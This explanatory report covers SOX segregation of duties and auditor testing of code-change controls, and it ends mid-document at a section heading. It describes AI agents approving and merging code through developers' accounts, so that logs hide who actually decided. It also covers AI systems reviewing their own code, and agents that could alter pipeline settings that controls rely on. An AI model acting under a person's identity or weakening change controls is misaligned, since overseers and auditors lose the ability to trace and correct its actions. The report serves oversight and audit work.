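# Segregation of duties when AI agents write and approve production changes

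## What is segregation of duties in software changes, and why do financial auditors test it?

Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that no single actor can make a change, approve it and put it into use. Accountants applied the idea to money first. For example, the clerk who enters a supplier's invoice does not also sign the payment. In software, the usual rule is that whoever changes a program the company already relies on needs someone else's approval before the change reaches production, the live systems that process real transactions.

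Financial auditors test segregation of duties in software changes because programs now do much of the bookkeeping. A person who can change the revenue calculation without review can alter reported revenue, on purpose or by mistake. Companies that report to US investors therefore commonly keep evidence that a second person approved each change, and auditors examine that evidence. AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now write, test and review code, and in some settings approve it, so a logged approval may no longer mean that a second person approved the change.

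### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) in 2002, after a run of corporate accounting scandals. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the finance chief to sign a certification in every annual and quarterly report. According to the statute's text on govinfo, the US government's document site, they certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition. They also certify that they are responsible for internal controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies and about any fraud, "whether or not material", by employees with a significant role in those controls.

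Section 404 covers internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the processes that give reasonable assurance that a company's financial statements are reliable. The text on govinfo requires each annual report to include management's assessment of whether those controls were effective at the end of the financial year. The audit firm must attest to that assessment unless the company is exempt.

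In an audit of ICFR, auditors test whether the company's own processes would have caught errors in its numbers, while in an ordinary audit they test whether the numbers are right. The governing standard is *AS 2201*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of US public companies. Under the standard, a company cannot call its ICFR effective if it has even one material weakness, meaning a deficiency or combination of deficiencies that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. Such a weakness may exist even when the statements contain no material misstatement. A company with a correct revenue figure can therefore still get an adverse opinion on its ICFR if the auditor concludes that a developer could have changed the figure without anyone noticing and that the gap is serious enough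 to be a material weakness.

Neither section mentions software or a second reviewer. The requirement comes indirectly, through the recognised framework that management measures its controls against and that the auditor must also use. This is typically the framework of COSO, a committee of accounting and finance bodies, according to KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting Handbook* (2025). Under control activities, one of the framework's five components, COSO expects management to divide incompatible duties, or to choose alternative controls where dividing them is impractical. Company policy and audit practice determine who must approve a code change.

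### Which companies need an auditor's opinion

Nearly every company that files annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, must publish management's assessment. Fewer need the auditor's opinion on ICFR. The dividing line is public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) sets out the current classes. A company with a float of $700 million or more is a "large accelerated filer", and one with at least $75 million is an "accelerated filer". Both classes need the opinion, with two exceptions:

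- A rule change in the Federal Register's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020) took out companies that qualify as smaller reporting companies and have annual revenue under $100 million.
- Congress exempted "emerging growth companies" in 2012. A company can keep that status for about five years after going public, but loses it sooner if its revenue reaches $1.235 billion, if it issues a lot of debt or if it becomes a large accelerated filer.

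The SEC classed 35.4 percent of the companies that filed on domestic forms in 2024 as large accelerated filers, and roughly another 13 percent as accelerated filers. Some of the accelerated filers are exempt from needing an auditor's opinion because they are emerging growth companies, so between a third and a half of all these companies need one.

That share may soon shrink. On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed to require the opinion only from large accelerated filers and to make that class much smaller. According to the SEC's fact sheet, *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), a company would join the class only after it had a float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and had been reporting for at least five years. The class would fall to 19.2 percent of companies, though these account for 93.5 percent of total public float. The SEC can attempt this without a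 new act of Congress because section 404 exempts companies that are neither accelerated filers nor large accelerated filers "as those terms are defined" in the SEC's own rule.

Whether that cross-reference can support so large a change is disputed. The law professor Georgiev (2026) objected in a comment letter that Congress designed the emerging-company exemptions as a temporary on-ramp, and that the proposal would make them the default for about 81 percent of companies. Audit firms could also lose more than $400 million in fees, according to a Financial Times report cited in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026). The proposal was still pending in autumn 2026, so the existing thresholds apply.

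Companies would still have to control software changes after adoption. Executives would still certify, and management would still assess ICFR every year. A mid-sized company would no longer have an outside opinion on that assessment, but its auditor might keep testing some of the same controls because relying on good controls can reduce other audit work.

Other countries have similar rules. Since 2008, Japan's J-SOX, part of its Financial Instruments and Exchange Act, has required listed companies to assess their ICFR and auditors to audit that assessment. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, boards should declare whether their material controls were effective at the balance sheet date, for financial years starting in 2026 or later. A company may depart from this provision if it explains why, and no auditor's opinion is required.

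### From code to the accounts

Under AS 2201, auditors work from the top down. They start with the financial statements, identify the accounts where a material misstatement is reasonably possible, and then look for the controls that would prevent one. At a company that bills by computer, auditors who start from revenue soon reach the billing code.

A hypothetical company sells a card-payment terminal for $300 and a year of support for $900, or both together for $960, a discount of $240. Under US accounting rules, the company normally spreads such a discount over both items in proportion to their separate prices, so 20 percent comes off each. The split affects when the company records revenue, because it records the terminal's revenue on delivery and the support revenue month by month.

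Marketing advertises the offer as "$240 off support". Someone asks for the billing system to handle the new offer. An authoring agent (an AI agent that writes or modifies code) takes the wording literally and changes the allocation so that the whole discount comes off support.

| Per bundle | Discount spread over both items | Whole discount on support |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal, recorded on delivery | $240 | $300 |
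| Support, recorded over 12 months | $720 | $660 |
| Total price | $960 | $960 |
| Revenue recorded in the first month | $300 | $355 |

The customer's bill is the same either way, so no customer will complain. But if the company delivers 100,000 bundles at the start of the last month of its financial year, the change pulls $5.5 million of revenue forward into that year. The change might be correct, because the rules allow a company to assign a discount to one item when there is observable evidence that it belongs there, though an advertising slogan is very unlikely to be enough. Somebody has to make an accounting judgement about that evidence, even though the change looks like a few lines of arithmetic.

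The company also has an automated control, a program that adds up the allocated amounts before the system posts a sale to the accounts and blocks the entry if they do not equal the contract price. Both columns of the table add up to $960, so the program blocks neither. It was built to catch lost or duplicated amounts, and it does that well. Because the control is also code, anyone able to change the allocation unnoticed could perhaps change the control too.

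For this reason auditors also examine the IT general controls, which cover access, program changes and operations, and on which the controls inside each application depend. According to KPMG, IT general controls support the continued operation of automated controls and the integrity of the data in a company's systems. An auditor who saw the allocation program work correctly in March can rely on it in November only with some assurance about what happened to it in between. Change-management controls provide that assurance. They are meant to ensure that people authorise, test and approve changes to live systems before the changes are used.

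### The classic division of duties

In its traditional form, a software change passes through five steps and several hands.

| Step | Who usually does it | Reason for keeping it apart from writing |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The business side, such as finance | Developers do not decide alone what the billing system should do |
| Write | A developer | |
| Test | A tester, or the staff who asked for the change | Authors tend to test the cases they had in mind |
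| Approve | A manager or a change board | Someone accountable accepts the change before it goes live |
| Deploy | An operations or release team | The author cannot put unapproved code into production |

This arrangement mostly catches errors, such as the misread slogan in the billing example. Fraud is a more serious concern, and the PCAOB notes that controls are usually more likely to miss a misstatement due to fraud than one due to error. A third risk is an unauthorised change that is neither error nor fraud. For example, a developer might successfully repair something on the live system without anyone in finance learning that the calculation has changed.

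Companies enforce segregation of duties through access rights. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes the roles in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for storing and releasing code. Developers belong in the "Contributors" role, which lets them modify code, while separate administrator roles manage releases. ISACA tells auditors to closely examine any developer with rights beyond that role. At a minimum, contributors should not administer the pool of machines that carries out deployments, because that would let them bypass the approval workflow and put code into production themselves.

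Even with the right permissions, segregation of duties has always had weaknesses. It assumes that the second person is independent of the first, so two people who collude can each perform their part of the procedure and leave flawless records. A senior manager can also pressure the approver or order the change through, which auditors call management override. The PCAOB considers controls against management override especially important at smaller companies, where senior managers perform more of the controls themselves.

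Small teams may have too few people to separate the roles. In a team of three developers, one may hold every role in the table, and the other two may be on holiday when billing breaks. The PCAOB accepts that a smaller, less complex company might meet its control objectives differently from a large one, and gives closer oversight by the audit committee as an example of how to address the risk of management override. In software, such a company often relies on a compensating control, which limits the harm that a deficient control could let through. For example, finance might compare each month's revenue per product with what it expected, and ask questions about the terminals.

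### Pull requests, merge gates and the vanished release team

Many development teams had stopped working in five separate steps well before AI agents arrived. They keep the official version of their code in a shared repository. To change it, a developer edits a copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change submitted for review before it is merged into the official version. The pull request shows the added and removed lines, and colleagues can comment on them, ask for corrections or approve the change.

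Meanwhile, automated tests run the new code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected answers. The platform then applies the merge gate, the rules a change must satisfy before it is merged. A typical gate requires passing tests and one approval from someone other than the author.

In the older arrangement, a release team would then schedule the change and install it, often weeks later. Continuous delivery eliminated much of this process. Teams that practise it release small changes frequently, sometimes many times a day, through a pipeline, which is a chain of automated steps that builds the software, tests it again and installs it in production. The pipeline deploys under its own account, so developers need no access to the live systems. A form of separation remains, because a second reviewer replaces the change board and the pipeline replaces the release team.

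Auditors have largely come to accept this. Its advantages are that a pipeline runs the same checks regardless of who wrote the change, and the platform logs every step. But much now depends on one approval and on settings that few people outside engineering ever see. Those settings determine whether administrators can skip the gate, whether an approval lapses if the author edits the code afterwards, and who may change the pipeline.

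In the billing example, the agent's pull request changes a dozen lines. The existing tests pass because they compare only the totals. If the reviewer approves the request, the new allocation could be live within the hour. The first chance to catch the mistake would then come at the end of the month, when someone in finance might notice that terminal revenue is a quarter higher than it should be.

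## How do auditors test change-management controls?

Auditors first judge whether a change-management control would stop a bad change if everyone followed it. Then they check a sample of real changes to see whether people followed it. They do this only for systems that matter to the accounts, and they update the results to the last day of the financial year, because their opinion applies to that date.

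The PCAOB wrote AS 2201 to cover controls of every kind, from a signature on a payment to a merge gate. The standard contains no procedure for pull requests and no sample sizes, so all code-specific testing follows customs that audit firms have developed from its general paragraphs. Where the standard uses the word "should", an auditor who omits the step must show that another procedure met the same objective.

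### From the accounts to the code

Auditors work down from the financial statements to the assertions in each significant account that could be materially wrong, such as that recorded sales took place or that they appear at the right amount. The PCAOB suggests that auditors ask "what could go wrong?" in each account. At the company that sells card terminals with a year of support, for example, the system could split a bundle's price wrongly between the terminal and the support.

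Next the auditor looks for controls that would catch such an error, starting with company-wide controls. If one of these is precise enough to catch a material error by itself, the auditor does not need to test other controls for that risk. A monthly comparison of revenue by product might qualify. A general review of the quarter's results probably would not, because a $5.5 million shift between products could go unnoticed.

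Auditors assess information technology as part of the same exercise, and the PCAOB warns against treating it as a separate evaluation. *The IT Risk Renaissance*, by the accounting firm BDO, describes the usual steps. Auditors list the applications that process the transactions, find the controls inside them, then test the IT general controls on which those controls depend. BDO wrote these steps for audits under private-company standards, but the logic is the same. If there are few transactions and few automated steps, an auditor can instead check sales against documents from outside the system. With 100,000 bundles in a month, the auditor will almost certainly have to rely on the program.

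KPMG divides an IT system into four layers (application, database, operating system and network) and counts an IT risk as relevant only if there is a reasonable possibility that it would disable an automated control or corrupt the data in the system. The relevant risks depend largely on whether the company can change the code. If it can, the auditor has to consider unapproved or faulty changes and who can install changes in production. If the company bought a package and cannot change the source code, it still has to control its own settings and evaluate the vendor's updates before installing them. Backup and recovery risks may not be relevant.

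The remaining list is fairly short. It includes the billing repository, the pipeline that deploys the billing code, and the database that holds the prices, but not the marketing website, since no failure there could materially misstate the accounts.

### Following one change from request to release

Auditors usually perform a walkthrough before they test anything in bulk. As the PCAOB describes it, they follow one transaction from its origin to the financial records, using the same documents and systems as the company's staff. IT auditors customarily do the same with a software change. They open one pull request, find the business request behind it, read the test results and the approval, and find the change's entry in the deployment log.

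Auditors question the people who do the work at each important step, and the PCAOB wants these questions to go beyond the single change used as an example. An auditor might ask a reviewer what she looks at first, what she does with a change she does not understand, and when she last rejected one. If she cannot remember rejecting any, the auditor will want to know more, although the reason may be that her colleagues are careful.

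Auditors test a control's design by asking whether it can effectively prevent or detect a material error or fraud if people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as prescribed. A walkthrough is ordinarily enough to answer this question. A merge gate that requires an approval can still fail the test if the approval stays valid after the author adds more code. The author can then have a harmless version approved and merge a different one, and the log will show an approval from a second person. Auditors find such gaps by reading the gate's settings. A sample of past changes would reveal the gap only if someone had already used it.

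If a small company relies on alternative controls because it cannot separate the roles, the auditor has to evaluate whether those alternatives are effective.

### Evidence that the control operated

Auditors also test whether a control operates as designed, because a sound design does little if people ignore it. The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and shows how each applies to the approval of code changes.

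| Test | Applied to code approval | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask reviewers how they approve changes | Whether they do what they say |
| Observation | Watch a reviewer at work | What happens when no auditor is present |
| Inspection | Read the logged approvals for a sample of changes | How carefully the reviewer read the code |
| Re-performance | Review the same changes again, independently | Little, if the auditor understands the code |

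Inquiry alone is never sufficient evidence that a control is effective. Auditors can easily re-perform the mechanical part of a merge gate by trying to merge an unapproved change in a test repository and checking whether the platform blocks it. Re-performing the review itself is much harder because the auditor would have to understand both the billing code and the accounting rule for discounts. Tests of code approval therefore commonly stop at inspection.

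An approval log is good evidence of which account approved a change and when, but weak evidence of what the reviewer thought about it. Auditors could accept this limitation as long as each account belonged to a person whose job included reading the code.

### The change test in practice

The auditor starts with a list of every change that reached production during the period, called the population. The auditor wants this list from the system that installed the changes, such as the pipeline's deployment log, rather than from the ticketing system, where staff request and approve work. A developer who bypassed the procedure probably did not open a ticket, so a list of tickets would omit the changes the test is most meant to catch. The PCAOB (2024) gives an accounting parallel in the wording it adopted for its sampling standard, AS 2315: confirming the receivables a company has recorded will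 not reveal any it left out.

The auditor then has to confirm that the list is complete. A common method is to watch an engineer run the query, check its dates and filters, and confirm that the number of rows matches the system's own count. The auditor can also work in the opposite direction, by picking some program files that are live in production, noting when each last changed, and looking for those changes in the list. The auditor should also ask whether code can reach production by any other route, such as a second pipeline or a direct edit to the database.

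In both the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles, about 17 percent of the PCAOB's comment forms, the written findings that inspectors send to audit firms, included deficiencies in testing the accuracy and completeness of data and reports. That figure covers data of every kind, but some cases directly concerned software changes. According to Protiviti, a consulting firm, inspection staff found an audit team that had not tested the list it used as the population for its access and change-management tests. The observation comes from the PCAOB's *Staff Update and Preview of 2022 Inspection Observations* (2023), which represents the views of staff and is not a rule.

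Once the list is reliable, the auditor draws a sample at random and asks the same four questions about each change.

| Question | Evidence | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone authorise the work? | A request from the business side | The request describes different work |
| Did someone test it? | Test results for the version that went live | The tests ran on an earlier version |
| Did approval come before deployment? | The time of each | Deployment at 15:55, approval at 16:40 |
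| Did someone other than the author approve it? | The people behind the two accounts | The author approved it from a second account |

Many companies let staff deploy an urgent fix first and obtain approval within a day or so. Auditors test these changes separately, against that rule.

Most of this work is comparing names and times, which is easy to automate. Microsoft's *SOX Change Management Testing Agent* describes two AI agents that do much of the checking for the company's auditors. One extracts the tester's name, the approver's name and the dates from each ticket, and fills in a provisional pass or fail. The other marks where each item appears in the source document. Microsoft says the agents save 850 hours and $185,000 a year and leave auditors more time for exceptions that need judgement. The agents can speed up the reading of approval records, but they don't add any information to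 those records.

### The access tests that go with it

Because the change test covers only changes recorded in the log, auditors also test who can put changes into production. KPMG treats the approval and testing of changes as a separate risk from the ability to put them into production, so a company needs controls for both.

The auditor obtains a list of every account that can merge without approval, deploy by hand, edit the pipeline or alter settings in the live application. Each account's rights should match its holder's job. A developer on the list is a problem even if the approval log shows no violations, because that developer could change the billing code without the change appearing in the log. The auditor also checks that the company promptly removes rights when people leave or change jobs, and that its sign-in procedure keeps unauthorized people out.

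Shared and system accounts need particular care because their names do not identify who used them. For the pipeline's own account, it is useful to find out who can obtain its credentials or change the instructions the pipeline runs.

### How much a clean sample proves

Audit firms set their sample sizes in internal manuals that they mostly don't publish. For a control that operates many times a day, auditors customarily test 25 to 60 items, with the lower figure for lower risk. BDO uses the familiar lower figure as an example when it asks whether "a sample of 25" sales receipts is still enough, though that would test transactions rather than a control.

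Statistically, 25 is a small sample. If a share *p* of all changes lacks a proper approval, the chance that a random sample of *n* changes contains none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 25 clean items, the result is 11.3 percent. If more than 11.3 percent of the changes were deviations, a sample of 25 would be clean less than one time in twenty. The table shows the effect of larger samples at a company that makes 4,000 changes a year.

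| Clean items in the sample | 95% upper bound on the deviation rate | Deviations among 4,000 changes at that rate | Chance of a clean sample if 2% of changes deviate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | about 450 | 60% |
| 59 | 5.0% | about 200 | 30% |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 40 | 0.2% |

One deviation among the 25 raises the upper bound to 17.6 percent, so an auditor who finds one often either extends the sample or concludes that the control did not work.

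A test that leaves room for 450 unapproved changes can still support an audit opinion, partly because the opinion covers the company's ICFR as a whole. The PCAOB does not require the auditor to gather enough evidence for an opinion on each control separately, though riskier controls require more evidence. The sample of approvals is one source of evidence, alongside the access tests, the tests of automated controls and whatever checks finance performs on revenue. The auditor must also test the revenue figure itself, however good the controls appear to be.

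The PCAOB also accepts that a control can be effective without operating perfectly, because internal control provides reasonable assurance, not certainty. An unapproved change is a deviation from the procedure, but most unapproved changes do no harm to the accounts, and normally only a small fraction materially misstate revenue. The auditor still has to consider what each deviation means, since one deliberate evasion may matter more than several late signatures.

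This defence of sampling is convincing when reviewers fail habitually, but weak when the failure is a single act. If reviewers approved every Friday change without checking it, a fifth of all changes might be affected, and a sample of 25 would miss them all only about 0.4 percent of the time. A single bad change among 4,000 would have a 0.6 percent chance of being in that sample.

Even then, the auditor might not notice it. The pull request that moved the whole discount onto support was made in response to a request, and its tests passed. If a second person approved it before deployment, it would pass all four questions in the change test.

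A larger sample would not help with that problem. Because the platform records every change, a company or its auditor can use software to compare the author, approver and times for all 4,000. This removes the sampling error and is well worth doing. But auditors also face what AS 2315 calls "nonsampling risk". They can apply a procedure to every item and still miss a material misstatement, for example because the procedure does not suit the objective. Comparing account names for every change will find all the authors who approved their own work from the same account, but it cannot detect careless approvals.

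### The person who performs the control

The quality of an approval depends on who gives it, so the PCAOB requires auditors to determine both whether the control operated as designed and whether the person performing it has "the necessary authority and competence".

A junior developer who reviews her manager's code may see a mistake but feel unable to block the change, while a release manager may be free to block any change but unable to read the code. In the billing example, competence includes knowing that an advertising slogan is poor evidence for assigning a discount to one item, which a very good programmer might not know. The approval record would look the same in all these cases, so auditors have to use other evidence to assess the reviewer, such as job descriptions, training, experience and the answers people give in a walkthrough.

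Competence also affects how much evidence the auditor needs. The PCAOB lists it as a factor in a control's risk, along with changes in the people who perform the control and how much judgement the control requires. A company that replaces its senior billing reviewer in June should expect the auditor to ask more questions about the second half of the year.

AS 2201 defines competence for people whose work the auditor wants to use, such as internal auditors, but not for people who perform controls. Competence means attaining and maintaining enough understanding and knowledge to do assigned tasks ably. Objectivity, which the standard also requires of people whose work the auditor uses, means doing those tasks impartially and with intellectual honesty. The auditor should not use the work of people who rank low on either. For code reviewers, the nearest equivalent to the objectivity requirement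 is the rule that authors may not approve their own changes. The PCAOB issued the standard in 2007, when code review meant review by people, and its wording does not settle whether an AI reviewer could qualify.

### Automated controls and benchmarking

A fully automated control does not depend on an operator who might get tired or defer to a manager. The program that adds up the allocated amounts, for example, does so the same way every time. Auditors therefore customarily test an automated control once for each kind of case, whereas they would test a manual control 25 times or more. According to the PCAOB, auditors would generally expect an automated control to carry lower risk, but only if the relevant IT general controls are effective.

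That condition matters because a single test shows only how the program behaved on the day of the test. For the rest of the year, the auditor relies on the tests of change and access controls.

The PCAOB lets auditors carry this reasoning from one year to the next, a strategy it calls benchmarking. The auditor tests an automated control thoroughly once and treats the result as a baseline. In later years the auditor may conclude, without repeating the test, that the control still works. To do so, the auditor must keep testing the controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations, find them effective, and verify that the automated control has not changed since the baseline.

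The classic case for benchmarking is purchased software whose vendor does not allow anyone to modify the source code. For other systems, the PCAOB suggests a report of the dates on which the company compiled its production programs. A modern repository can supply better evidence because it holds each file's full history. However, a control is less suited to benchmarking if the application around it changes often, and teams that practise continuous delivery may change their applications every day.

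A control can also stop working when nobody has changed its code. Many controls depend on tables and settings. A program that calculates interest, for example, needs a correct table of rates. Changes in the business can also make a control fail. The PCAOB gives the example of a control designed for a file that holds only positive amounts, which fails once credits appear in the file. Auditors therefore have to establish a new baseline from time to time, and sooner where an error would have serious consequences.

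A merge gate combines an automated control with a manual one. The rule that blocks unapproved changes is automated, so an auditor can test it once and then monitor its settings for changes. The approval itself is manual, and its effectiveness depends on the reviewer. An auditor who tested only the rule would know that every change had been approved, but not how well it had been reviewed.

If change-management controls fail, the auditor can no longer justify testing each automated control only once or using last year's baseline. The remaining options are to test the affected automated controls repeatedly during the year or to check far more of the company's revenue directly. BDO warns auditors against applying such a failure to every part of the audit, and against assuming too readily that it does not affect their work.

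### From the test date to year-end and beyond

In the autumn, a typical audit team might test changes made from January to September, and then carry out roll-forward procedures to extend its conclusion to year-end. Under PCAOB standards, the extra work depends on the control's risk, the strength of the earlier evidence, the length of the remaining period and any significant changes in ICFR since the test. If the risk is low, asking staff whether anything has changed may be enough, although inquiry alone does not usually suffice.

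Suppose the company lets a review agent approve minor changes from October 1. That could well be a significant change in the control, so asking staff about it would hardly be enough. The auditor would have to evaluate the new design and test changes that went through it. The opinion on ICFR applies to year-end, so the auditor can disregard the old arrangement for that opinion if the new one has run long enough to test. But the audit of the financial statements covers the whole year, so an auditor who wants to rely on change controls for that audit also has to test the old arrangement, with a separate sample. A company that switches in December may leave too little time to show that the new control works.

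An amended version of AS 2201 takes effect on December 15, 2026, but its testing paragraphs are unchanged. The amendments reword one item in the planning paragraph, on risks the auditor learned of when deciding whether to accept or keep the client, and add a paragraph about faults in the audit itself. They are part of a package built around QC 1000, a new standard for quality control inside audit firms. The PCAOB (2025) postponed the package by a year. In September, the PCAOB (2026) adopted looser versions of some QC 1000 requirements, subject to SEC approval, and kept the December date.

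The added paragraph applies when an audit firm discovers a deficiency in its own work after issuing the report on ICFR. Unless investors have probably stopped relying on the report, the firm should follow the PCAOB's *AS 2901*, which takes effect on the same day. If the original evidence did not support the opinion, the firm has to obtain more or, if it cannot, act to prevent further reliance on the report. For example, a firm might learn that the list from which it sampled production changes had omitted those from a second pipeline. If the opinion lacked enough support without those changes, the firm would have to test them.

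## What do AI agents now do in the change process, and what do the records show?

AI agents now take part in most steps of a software change, and in some teams they also approve and merge it. Code platforms record which account took each step, on which version of the code, and when. These records do not show who decided that a change was acceptable. If an agent works through a developer's account, its approvals look the same as the developer's own.

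### Review agents that can approve

GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code, has an AI assistant called Copilot that reviews pull requests. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, administrators have been able since September 2026 to let Copilot submit approvals that count toward the number a repository requires. If a repository requires one approval before merging, Copilot's could be the only one.

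Copilot's approval feature is off by default and still in public preview, a trial stage. Administrators can turn it on for a whole organisation or for individual repositories. They can also limit it to certain file paths, so a company could let Copilot approve changes to its documentation but not to its billing code. If someone adds code after Copilot approves, the platform dismisses the approval, as it would a person's.

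Copilot reviews from its own account, so an auditor who lists the approvers can find its approvals and ask whether they should count as independent review. Its influence is harder to see when its approval feature is off. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment does not count toward the approval gate, but a hurried reviewer might approve because of it, and the platform would then record the approval as a person's.

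### More changes than people can read

One reason to hand reviews to agents is the number of changes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, merged an average of about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September, though the September figure seems to be close to a peak (Anthropic, 2026). *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart of daily merges, which starts at around 1,000 on weekdays in January, reaches about 17,000 in early September and peaks at 30,401 on September 9. At ten minutes per change, 625 people would need a full eight-hour day to review 30,000 changes.

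The Anthropic team that builds Claude Code, the company's coding agent, keeps its code in a separate repository but has the same problem. Claude writes about 90 percent of that code (Wang, *How the Claude Code team does code review*, 2026). Before a pull request exists, one agent runs the tests and a second reviews the change afresh. Once the pull request is open, more agents look for bugs and security problems, and any unresolved finding blocks the merge. A classifier then sorts the change by risk and determines whether it needs approval from two people, one person or nobody. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

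The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, and that person can be the author. A change could therefore go through without a second person, which classic segregation of duties does not allow.

Between June and September, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40 percent. These results are encouraging so far, but the revert rate includes only changes that someone noticed were wrong. The billing change that applied a whole discount to support would cause no failure that a developer could see, so it would count as a success until someone in finance questioned it.

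### Who starts and who merges

Anthropic sells coding agents, so its own use of them is not typical. For a broader picture, Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, traced 29,585 pull requests in public repositories from creation to merge or closure. All were made with one of five AI coding tools. The study classified each pull request by who made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and who merged it.

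Agents started at least 96 percent of the pull requests made with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people started at least 95.6 percent of those made with both OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. With all five, people merged nearly all the pull requests. Automated accounts merged 54, or 0.24 percent of those merged.

Chung and Hassan examined all 54 changes merged by an automated account. In 33 of them, a person had completed a review before the merge, so a person had probably already accepted the change. The other 21 had no recorded review. An agent may have acted alone in some of these, or a person may have set the platform to merge once the tests passed. The event logs record who executed the merge but not who decided on it, so they can't be used to tell these cases apart.

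The method of classifying accounts may partly explain why people dominate these figures almost completely. The researchers counted an account as an agent's if GitHub marked it as a bot or its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude", and counted every other account as a person's. An agent that merged a change through a developer's login would therefore have counted as human.

A merge by a person also doesn't mean that anyone reviewed the change. About three quarters of the pull requests made with OpenAI's tools went from development to their outcome with no recorded review. Chung and Hassan point out that when there was a review, a 30-second "Looks Good To Me" and a careful reading look the same in the log. The data are also fairly old, since more than 90 percent of the pull requests date from the second and third quarters of 2025, about a year before Copilot's approvals could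 satisfy a gate.

AI review of AI-written code grew quickly in the same period. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million public pull requests by agents in data from January 2024 to April 2026. AI products had reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8 percent. The number of these AI-reviewed pull requests rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

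The same product wrote and reviewed the code in most cases (208,145 pull requests), and Copilot accounted for four fifths of these. A different product reviewed 45,269 pull requests, some of which the product that wrote the code also reviewed. The first AI review typically arrived within five minutes, perhaps often before any colleague had opened the pull request.

These counts are minimums, because the researchers could identify agents only by the signatures and account names the agents left. A review in this dataset may be only a few comments. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not collect reviews by people, so their figures cannot show how many changes reached the main code without a person reading them.

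### What developers say they check

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about their habits in August and September 2026. They distinguished reviewing the code an agent has written from approving the actions it asks to take while it works, such as running a command or reading a file. These actions can have effects that never appear in a pull request.

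About half the respondents said that they carefully review most or all of the generated code. Of these, 61 percent often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other respondents. The difference was not statistically significant. One of the seven types of action was changes to pipelines, infrastructure and production settings. A developer who approves such a request without close review may let an agent alter the systems that the company's change controls depend on.

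Half of respondents agreed that they sometimes approve agent-written code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the volume. Only 20 percent log or audit what their agents do, so many teams could not check those actions later.

These are self-reports from volunteers, about a third of whom answered as freelance or independent developers. The researchers discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions, many because respondents had finished implausibly fast. The survey is decent evidence that partial reading is common, but an auditor cannot use it to estimate how common it is at a listed company with formal controls.

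### A startup whose agents used people's accounts

The repository studies relied on public logs, which do not show what happened before someone clicked "approve". *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) uses both the platform's records for one company and the saved transcripts of many of the agent sessions behind them. Manji is the technical lead of that company, Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds.

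Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a service provider protects its clients' data. SOC 2 does not require review by two people, but the company chose to use approvals by someone other than the author as evidence that it controlled its changes.

The engineering team had a technical lead and two software engineers, and all their agents ran on Claude Code. The lead directed many sessions at once, each with a written brief. Some sessions wrote code, a "project-management" session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and an "orchestrator" session integrated the results and ran the merges.

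No agent had its own identity. The lead's sessions used his GitHub account, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the merge gate's settings. The engineers' sessions used the engineers' accounts.

The team merged 786 pull requests between July 21 and October 16, 2026. Manji linked 657 of them (84 percent) to agents because they either carried an explicit marker or came from the lead's account, where agents opened nearly all pull requests.

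### Recomputing the merge gate

The gate at Bashi AI covered two branches, or lines of development: the main branch, which holds the official version of the code, and the production branch. A change could enter either branch only if an account other than the author's had approved it and it had passed a required test. In principle, the platform blocked all other changes.

Manji checked whether it did so in practice. He wrote an algorithm that uses the stored records, not the gate's settings, to determine whether each merge should have gone through. It relies on each code revision's unique identifier, which the platform attaches to every approval and test run.

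Take a pull request whose final revision is *h* and which someone merged at time *t*. The algorithm checks two conditions:

- **Approval:** an account other than the author's approved revision *h* before *t*. This approval must be the reviewer's latest review before the merge, and it must not have lapsed through dismissal.
- **Test:** among the runs of the required test on *h* that started before *t*, the latest one succeeded and also finished before *t*.

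The merge passes only if both conditions hold. Together they expose late approvals and code added after an approval. The algorithm also retrieves every attempt at a test, because a successful rerun after the merge could otherwise hide an earlier failure.

The whole check took roughly a thousand read-only requests to the platform, so a company could easily run it on a regular schedule.

| Period | Merges | Valid approval of the final revision | Passed both conditions |
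|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to September 27 | 391 | 105 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, September 28 to October 2 | 59 | 41 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, from October 3, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 (98%) |
| Enforced, from October 3, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 263 (100%) |

The table omits 63 merged pull requests from a bot that updates third-party components. During the setup period, administrators could merge without an approval, and most merges had none. From October 3, every merge into the main branch passed. An auditor who saw only these results could reasonably call the control effective.

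### Seventy-one approvals from an unknown decider

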